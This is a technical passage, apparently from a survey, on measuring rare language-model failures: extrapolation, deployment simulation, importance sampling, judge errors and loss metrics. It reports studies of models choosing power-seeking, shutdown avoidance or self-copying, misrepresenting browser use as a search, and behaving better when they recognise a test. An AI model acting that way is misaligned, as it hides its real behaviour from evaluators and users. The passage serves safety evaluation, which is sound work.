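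The line would be nearly straight if a single token determined whether the model refused or complied. The ratio of the complying token's probability to the refusing token's is e raised to the difference between their logits, which changes linearly with a. When compliance is rare, this ratio nearly equals the probability of complying, so the logarithm of that probability is also nearly linear in a.

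If many steps contribute to a failure, the logarithm of the failure rate may not change linearly with a. For example, if the original is the fair coin and the less safe version is the 0.9 coin, the mixtures at a = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 land heads 84%, 75% and 63% of the time, and 35%, 9.1% and 0.83% of sets have at least 18 heads. A straight line through the logarithms of the last three rates predicts 0.15% for the fair coin, 7.6 times the true rate. The true curve gets steeper near the fair coin because typical sets fall further short of 18 heads.

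The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the original model fails in one way with probability 0.000001 and in another with probability 0.000009, and the less safe version fails more often only in the first way. The measured rates then mainly reflect the first kind of failure, and the line may predict 0.000001, a tenth of the true total. Collecting more answers makes the fitted line more precise but corrects neither error.

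The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. They tried to predict which harmful requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, using only requests it had refused 100 times in a row. Extrapolation distinguished these requests from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampler drew every answer from the altered version, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the importance weights.

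This tests only the ranking of the estimates, so the method would separate the two groups equally well if every estimate were ten times too high. A tester could look for such errors by reweighting answers from the mixtures to match the original model, since both models' token probabilities are available. For long answers the weights may be too uneven to give a clear result, but for short ones they could reveal a bend that the fitted line misses.

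## From one prompt to a whole deployment

An estimate for one prompt says little about a deployed model, which receives a great many different prompts. Its overall failure rate is the average

P = E[p(x)]

where x is a prompt drawn at random from the deployment's traffic and p(x) is the probability that the model's response to it is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(x) the elicitation probability.

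Over n messages, the expected number of failures is nP. If the messages are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nP)

A service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day and fails on one in a million produces about 2,500 failures a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a day below 1%, the failure probability per message, P, would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹². A test of a million representative messages is far too small to show this. Even if the test finds no failures, the rule of three allows for up to 7,500 failures a day.

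### A few bad prompts

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability of 1%, and every other prompt has a probability of one in a billion. The average is again one in a million, but the bad prompts cause 99.9% of the failures. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, a tester who knows the exact value of p(x) for every prompt in the set would still predict 2.5 failures a day instead of 2,500.

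Accurate values of p(x) still help. In this example, reaching a relative error of 10% takes 100 million prompts with one response per prompt, but one million with exact values. The remaining error comes from which prompts happen to be in the sample, so a per-prompt estimator can't reduce it.

*SCARCE* (2026) describes real traffic as mostly benign queries mixed with a small adversarial subpopulation. If testers can tell the groups apart, they can estimate each group's failure rate, multiply it by the group's share of traffic, and add up the results. If only the shares change later, testers can reuse the same rates and recompute the sum with the new shares.

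### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues use a small test set to forecast the worst prompts in a much larger deployment. Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that only one prompt in n exceeds. This is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts, which they call the worst-query risk. They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x))

Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples, proves that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which the chance of exceeding a high score t falls exponentially:

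ln P(ψ(x) > t) ≈ at + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the left side to −ln n and converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln Q(n) ≈ e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor. For example, suppose Q(100) is e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, and Q(1,000) is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. The logarithm has halved from −20 to −10, so the forecast for Q is e⁻⁵ (0.7%) at 10,000 prompts and e^(−2.5) (8%) at 100,000. Developers can so use a test in which the model never fails to predict that a large deployment will include a prompt on which it fails one time in 12.

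The case for the Gumbel type is partly an analogy. A language model's training loss falls as a power of the amount of training, and Jones and colleagues reason that picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel type fits a particular model and behaviour, so the assumption needs testing.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each. They tested the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, mostly by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer. To study misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and asked it two-choice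 questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table gives typical errors, converted from average errors in the logarithm of the forecast quantity. Test sets ranged from 100 to 1,000 prompts. The log-normal baseline fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
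| Worst-query risk, harmful answer, 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts that make a harmful keyword likely | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice, 10,000 to 90,000 system prompts | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned choice likely | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

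The errors behind the 47-fold figure vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. These errors mostly concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the Gumbel method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

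The very small error for misaligned choices is less impressive than it looks, because many test sets already contained a system prompt that made the misaligned choice likely. The typical error was 1.5-fold in test sets where no system prompt gave the misaligned choice a probability above one half.

A fixed sentence is also easier to forecast than harmful information that could appear in any wording. To test the harder case, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their worst-query forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three when using the highest value in the test set as the forecast.

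All these deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to 2.5 billion is an increase of more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to continue, but checking this would take millions to billions of prompts.

### Supplying the forecast with better estimates

The method needs values of p(x) far below what 500 responses can measure. Jones and colleagues suggest estimating them with importance sampling, and Dorman and colleagues likewise propose combining detailed estimates for a few prompts with extrapolation to many. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, which introduced logit path extrapolation, treats estimating p(x) for one prompt and extrapolating to many prompts as related but different problems.

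The per-prompt estimates don't need to be precise. In the example above, a tenfold overestimate of Q(100) would lower the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 8% to 4%, and a tenfold overestimate of Q(1,000) would raise it to 32%. However, if a sampler misses the failure on one of the riskiest prompts, its estimate is zero, which has no finite score, so the fit would be distorted or missing a point.

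### Replaying real conversations

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Their experiments could not test this assumption because both sets came from a single pool of generated prompts. Deployment simulation, which uses conversations with an old model to predict how a new one will behave, provides some evidence about it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the fraction showing each kind is the forecast of its rate in deployment. After release, they grade real responses the same way and compare the rates.

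In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and fixed its final GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates. The median error across the releases was 1.5-fold. Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's standard test of deliberately difficult prompts was correct in seven.

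The forecasts of absolute rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a baseline that assumed no change. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

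To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. The context and the model were then the same as in deployment, so any systematic difference had to come from the simulated environment. These differences explained most of the largest errors. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst error due to changes in the conversations would have been about 2.5-fold.

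Old conversations predicted these behaviours in new ones fairly well. Even WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave predictions that were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But the test covered successive models in one product, and the behaviours were common enough for their occurrences to be counted.

### Below one in 200,000

OpenAI says the experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. Unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to find. In their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic, the researchers assumed they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. They found none, which ruled out only rates above about 0.003%, or some 70,000 cases a day.

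Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the bias, but they have not tried it. Uesato and colleagues' result for controllers applies here too. With one response per conversation, it is best to sample conversations in proportion to P(x)√p(x), where P(x) is the conversation's frequency in real traffic and p(x) is the probability that the response is a failure.

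In the earlier example, suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of conversations, including every bad one. A tenth of the flagged conversations are then bad. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% would take about 100,000 responses to flagged conversations, instead of 100 million responses to ordinary traffic. If a rare-event sampler also measured p(x) accurately for each conversation, about 900 flagged conversations would be enough.

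The saving depends on the classifier. If it misses some bad conversations, the estimate will be too low, and checking the unflagged group for them again requires a very large sample. Even if a million unflagged responses contain no failures, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is three in a million, which is three times the estimate itself.

The sampler would have fairly good conditions, because the developer has the model's weights and the simulation needs only one response at a time. But hidden reasoning can make that response thousands of tokens long, which makes importance weights uneven.

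### New users and attackers

A new feature can attract users whose prompts resemble nothing in earlier traffic. Testers can adjust a group's share if the new prompts belong to a known group, but neither reweighting nor extrapolation can supply the failure rate of a new one. A group can also be too small to notice. When one prompt in 10,000 is bad, the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts probably all come from ordinary prompts, so the fitted line gives no information about the bad ones.

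Attackers create a different problem because they react to the model. Suppose someone tries 10,000 prompts and finds one that works 0.7% of the time, as in the extrapolation example. Sending that prompt 1,000 times gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success, so the worst prompt matters more than the average for this attacker. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not adapt in this way, and they list both adaptive attackers and new uses as open problems. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment as new prompts arrive, which would detect gradual changes better than a sudden new jailbreak.

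### Long runs and tools

Yang and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents, whose trajectories alternate between the model's tokens and the responses of tools such as a command line or a browser. If we alter only the model, each tool response has the same probability under the target system and the proposal, given everything before it. Those factors cancel, leaving

w(x) = product of P(token | history)/Q(token | history) over the model's own tokens

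We therefore don't need to know how probable a website's reply was. But the weights still multiply across tool calls, of which there may be hundreds, unless the tester knows which few decisions are critical and alters the model only there.

Long runs also take a lot of computing time. If each run takes ten minutes and one in a million fails, plain sampling needs about 1,900 years of computing to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%. Ideal splitting with 1,000 particles would need about 14,800 runs, or 100 days, for an error of 12%. Splitting is this efficient only with an excellent score for how close a run is to failure, and such a score may not exist when failures are abrupt.

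Splitting, path sampling and weighted ensembles also have to resume a run from the middle. For ordinary text, this means copying the text so far. For an agent, it also means restoring every file, database and account that the agent has changed. Testers can save and copy a self-contained virtual computer, but they can't unsend an email or rewind someone else's website. Importance sampling avoids this problem by starting every run from the beginning, but it uses an altered agent that causes harm more often and so must not have access to live systems.

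| Method | Long runs | Environments that cannot be rewound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Too many runs for rare failures | Usable |
| Importance sampling | Weights compound unless the changes are brief | Usable if each run can start afresh |
| Path sampling | Early steps seldom change | Not usable |
| Splitting and weighted ensembles | Usable with an informative score | Not usable |
| Extrapolation across prompts | Needs an estimate for each task first | Usable if the estimates are available |

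### Simulated tools

One way around both problems is to have a language model imitate the tools. The environment then consists largely of text and saved files, which are easy to copy. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

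Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it made this mistake 11.6% of the time. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs, misbehaviour rates were also similar to the real ones.

These tests don't cover the unusual runs that a rare-event sampler looks for. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less helpful once the new agent takes a different path, and a sampler would lead the agent onto such paths. They also note that unexpected tool failures often cause misbehaviour. If the simulator produces too few of these failures, the estimated probability of misbehaviour will be too low, however good the sampler is.

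### Agents that affect one another

Dependence between agents does not change the expected number of failures, as long as each agent's failure probability already includes the influence of the others, but it can greatly change how the failures are distributed. Suppose a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so the expected number of failures is one. If the agents are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If they work in groups of 1,000 whose members always fail together, that chance is only 0.1%, but 1,000 agents fail at once when it happens.

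Testing one agent alone can't reveal this, and it may give the wrong probability even for that agent. The tester has to treat the whole group's run as one trajectory. All the methods still apply in principle, but each run takes more compute, and splitting has to copy every agent and everything they share.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployment conversations. If a model misbehaved only in conversations it did not recognise as tests, and it recognised 99% of tests, the estimated failure rate would be 100 times too low.

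None of the samplers can correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because they all estimate failure rates from its behaviour in the test. Replaying real conversations helps by making the test look like normal use. But a low average rate of test recognition is less reassuring for rare failures, because the few situations that offer an unusual chance to do harm may be the ones that most resemble tests.

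There is much less evidence from working agents than from text. Yang et al., Liu et al. and Eshra et al. all tested their samplers on single responses. The 120,000 coding-agent runs were much closer to real use, but Williams et al. chose them by uniform sampling.

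## How to tell whether an estimate is right

Suppose a model can fail by two routes. Route A has a probability of 0.000001 and route B has a probability of 0.000009, so the true failure probability is 0.00001. A tester who knows only about route A builds a proposal that draws half its samples from the original model and half from failures by route A. Each failure by route A has a weight of about 0.000002, and every other sample has a weight of 2.

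In 10,000 draws, about 5,000 are failures by route A. Failures by route B can come only from the half drawn from the original model, and there is a 96% chance that none appears. If none does, the estimate is 0.000001, a tenth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 1%. In the other 4% of cases, a failure by route B appears with its weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.0002, 20 times the true value. The estimator is right on average, but its true relative error is about 420%.

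### What the usual checks detect

The effective sample size falls when a few samples have most of the weight. In the 96% of cases without route B, the failures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is the full 5,000. A single failure by route B reduces it to about 1. Although a low value is a reason to distrust the estimate, a high value is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. Yang and colleagues point out that the true mismatch between proposal and target can be arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

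Repeated independent runs measure how much the estimate depends on chance. But ten runs of 10,000 draws have a 64% chance of all missing route B, and their estimates would then still agree to within a few percent. Repetition finds the missing route only when there are enough draws in total for the proposal to produce it.

In the tests by Parulekar and Liu, five runs of their method on the same token typically differed by a factor of at most 1.26 (one standard deviation). Errors varied much more between tokens, by factors of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance, so a user who judged accuracy from repeated runs would have been far too confident.

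Repetition is also more informative if it covers the whole procedure. Yang and colleagues made many estimates from each trained copy of the model, which is enough to measure sampling error when the right answer is known. Without a known answer, a tester should also retrain the model from different random starting points, because any failures that one copy misses will be missing from all of its estimates.

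The Gelman–Rubin statistic applies to Markov chains. If W is the average variance of a quantity within a chain and V is the variance of the chains' means, then for long chains it is approximately

R = √(1 + V/W)

The usual limit of 1.1 on R allows V to be up to 21% of W. R can detect that some chains are stuck on route A and others on route B if the quantity differs between the routes. If every chain is on route A, R is close to 1. If the quantity is a record of failures and no chain has found any, V and W are both zero and R is undefined.

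Other signs of healthy chains can be just as misleading. Parulekar and Liu's chains efficiently explored the wrong distribution. Their sampler accepted close to the intended 57% of moves even in runs that greatly underestimated the probability. In the runs they examined, most of the correlation between a chain's current and earlier scores disappeared within 9 to 13 moves, and each level allowed 900.

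Confidence intervals based on differences between chains have a similar limitation. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some estimates changed by about half the width of these intervals.

### Looking for a missing route

Changing an assumption can reveal errors that new random numbers would miss. Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy the tails of their fitted activation distribution were and tested 12 tokens on hexadecimal prompts. The number of estimates that were more than a thousand times too low was zero with the heaviest tails, one with their default setting, six with lighter tails, and 11 with a normal distribution. A tester without reference values could not have counted these errors, but would have seen the estimates change greatly.

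Failures from other sources, such as user reports or manual red-teaming, provide another check. The tester computes each one's weight under the proposal and compares it with the weights of the sampled failures. For a language model, computing a weight takes one pass through the text with each model. In the example, a reported failure by route B would have a weight of 2, a million times the weight of the failures by route A. One such report is enough to show that the proposal neglects a route.

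The probabilities of known failures also give a lower bound. If three different failing texts have a total probability of 0.000003 under the original model, any estimate below that is wrong. The bound is usually weak for long texts, since each exact wording is extremely unlikely.

Plain sampling is a useful cross-check when failures are not too rare. In the example, 300,000 ordinary runs would contain three failures on average, but only 0.3 if the estimate of 0.000001 were right. Seeing three or more failures would be strong evidence against the estimate, because the chance of that would be only 0.4% if the estimate were right. For a one-in-a-billion event, this check would take too many runs.

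### When the judge is wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because the judge that labels failures makes mistakes. Let s be the fraction of true failures that the judge flags and f the fraction of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the true failure rate p is one in a million, the judge catches every failure, and its false-positive rate f is one in 10,000, the measured rate is 0.000101. That is about a hundred times too high, and only one flagged run in 101 is a real failure. Even a perfect sampler would not correct this error, because it comes from the judge.

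Biased sampling can make the judge's mistakes more prominent. In this example, the ideal proposal for "the judge flags this text" would produce false alarms 99% of the time. A proposal trained to raise the judge's rating may also find unnatural texts that the judge rates highly for no good reason. The readability index had this weakness, since it scored endless repetitions of the syllable "ru" as extremely difficult prose.

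Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. Their standard correction solves the equation above for p:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

This works well when p is much larger than f. Here, estimating p to within 10% requires knowing f to within 0.1%, which would take about ten billion harmless runs with reliable labels.

Checking only the flagged runs is more practical. The tester picks flagged runs at random in proportion to their importance weights, has people label them, and multiplies the judge's estimate by the fraction they confirm as failures. The weights matter because the share of flagged runs that are real failures can differ greatly between the proposal and the original model. When about 1% of flags are correct, reaching a relative error of 10% takes roughly 10,000 human labels.

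A second judge can reduce false alarms. If each judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless runs, and their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same harmless run only once in 100 million. But judges built from similar models tend to make similar mistakes. If just 1% of the first judge's false alarms also fooled the second, the joint false-alarm rate would be one in a million. With a true failure rate of one in a million, the measured rate would still be twice the true one.

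Neither remedy finds failures that the judge misses. A judge that misses half of all failures halves the estimate, and checking only the runs it flags won't reveal the error. To estimate how many it misses, people also have to label some unflagged runs, preferably those that came closest to being flagged.

### Measuring the error of an estimator

When the true probability p is known, researchers can measure the error of an estimate p̂, but the result depends on how they penalise different errors. The relative squared error, (p̂/p − 1)², penalises underestimates only lightly, so a method that always returns zero has an error of 1. For a one-in-a-million event, plain sampling with 1,000 runs has an average error of about 1,000, so by this measure it is far worse than always returning zero.

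Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect with a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates for this token were the worst of those they compared, and most were far too low. Yet when measured by relative squared error, they improved on plain sampling more than the estimates for any other token did.

The logarithmic error of an estimate p̂ is |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, where p is the true probability. It is 1 for an estimate ten times too high or too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The quantile log error is the 95th percentile of this error over repeated estimates, so a value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. A few extreme overestimates cannot dominate it, but it does not reflect how large the worst 5% of errors are.

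Wu and Hilton's benchmark used the Itakura–Saito loss, which charges more for underestimates:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

This is also infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss stays finite and lets the user choose how much more an underestimate should cost:

loss = p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

A larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily, γ gives extra weight to the rarest events, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. When γ and ε are zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives the balanced loss 2(√(p̂/p) + √(p/p̂) − 2).

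| Estimate | Relative squared error | Logarithmic error | Itakura–Saito | Balanced loss (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 2 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 2 | 94 | 16 |
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite | depends on ε |

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε and on how rare the event is. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used for the balanced loss, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. Methods that often return zero can therefore look better or worse depending on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε, the comparisons between their method and its closest rival hardly changed.

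They also wanted a proper loss, meaning that an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting the average of the possible probabilities. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. The average, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss, while 10⁻⁷ minimizes the expected squared logarithmic error. The unweighted Bregman loss is proper for every α, but the factor in front of the integral depends on the unknown p, and at α = 1.5 it makes 10⁻⁷ the best answer again.

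### How the ranking reverses

Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, and another's are exactly right for 96% of events but a thousand times too low for the other 4%. The second method has the lower balanced loss (2.4 versus 3.0), but the first has the lower Itakura–Saito loss (1.4 versus 40). The 95th percentile of the logarithmic error is 1 for the first method and 0 for the second, because the second method's errors all fall in the 5% of events that this measure excludes. If the second method were wrong by the same factor for 6% of events, its 95th percentile would jump from 0 to 3.

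Parulekar and Liu found the same kind of reversal between GA-AMLS, their splitting method, and QLD, which tends to overestimate. The table shows average losses over eight prompt distributions.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

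The choice of loss should depend on what the estimate is for. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods in general, and α between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. But a method can score well under a loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily just by inflating its estimates. For example, multiplying all of the second method's estimates by ten would cut its Itakura–Saito loss from 40 to about 5 without adding any information.

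The ranking of methods can also change with the rarity of the event. On the two-layer model, for targets with 5 to 20 occurrences in the reference sample, the balanced loss was 18 for GA-AMLS and 108 for QLD. For targets with at least 2,000 occurrences, it was 89 for GA-AMLS and 15 for QLD. A single average over both groups hides this difference.

### Testing on known probabilities

Precise reference values are easiest to obtain for artificial events, such as the appearance of a single token, for which Yang and colleagues had a formula. For events that required three tokens, the formula could replace only the final random draw, and the first two tokens still had to appear by chance. With 512,000 texts, the reference values for the rarest of these events had a relative error of 7% to 9%, compared with around 1% for single tokens. For ten-token texts that a classifier rated as profane, the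 researchers had to count occurrences, and the errors at the strictest threshold were 15% to 18%, even though these events were much more common.

Estimates are even harder to check for real failures labelled by another language model, because each reference value would take too many runs and judgements. One compromise is to test a method on milder versions of the failure that plain sampling can measure. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on tokens with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 before applying it to rarer ones. A method that fails on the milder events is unlikely to work on rarer ones, though passing this test doesn't guarantee that it will.

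A fair test also needs data that did not influence the design and competing methods that work properly. Parulekar and Liu developed their method on four prompt distributions and finalized it before testing it on the other four. They also corrected an error in the public code for QLD, the main competing method, which improved its results.

### Counting the full cost

A trained proposal may need very few samples once it exists, so a comparison of sample counts can be misleading. The full cost is

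training cost + number of samples × cost per sample

On the three-token events with a fixed order, Yang and colleagues' Iterative Unalignment always needed fewer samples than plain sampling, but it did not always save time:

| Event probability | Reduction in samples | Computing time compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 12-fold | 59 times as long |
| 0.0001 | 113-fold | 2.4 times as long |
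| 0.00003 | 388-fold | 1.4 times faster |
| 0.000001 | 2,090-fold | 35 times faster |

If one proposal serves many prompts or events, its training time can be divided among them, but a report should say so. Parulekar and Liu leave out the time spent collecting activations because all the targets for a given model and prompt distribution use the same ones. Even without that time, GA-AMLS took about 400 seconds per estimate on the two-layer model, while QLD took 1.3 seconds. The total should also include runs used to choose tilts, scores or training settings, including failed ones.

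### What to report

A failure probability has little meaning without the conditions under which it applies. A reader needs at least the following to interpret or repeat an estimate:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Event | The exact rule for a failure, including any threshold |
| Input distribution | The prompt, or the procedure for choosing prompts |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, length limit and any exclusion of unlikely tokens |
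| Judge | Model version, instructions and measured error rates |
| Budget | Samples, judge calls, training and tuning |
| Number of runs | How many times the whole procedure ran, with each result |
| Zero estimates | Their share, and whether averages include them |

Dorman and colleagues, for example, give the full prompt, the completion length and the temperature, and they published code.

Decoding settings can change a rare probability by many orders of magnitude. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature before choosing a token. If a dangerous token has a probability of one in a million at temperature 1 and a single safe token has nearly all the rest, the dangerous token's probability at temperature 0.5 is one in a trillion. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens, which would reduce the dangerous token's probability to zero.

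How we treat zeros matters just as much. Suppose a method returns zero in 90% of runs and ten times the true probability in the other 10%. Its average is correct, its median is zero, and its average without the zeros is ten times the true probability.
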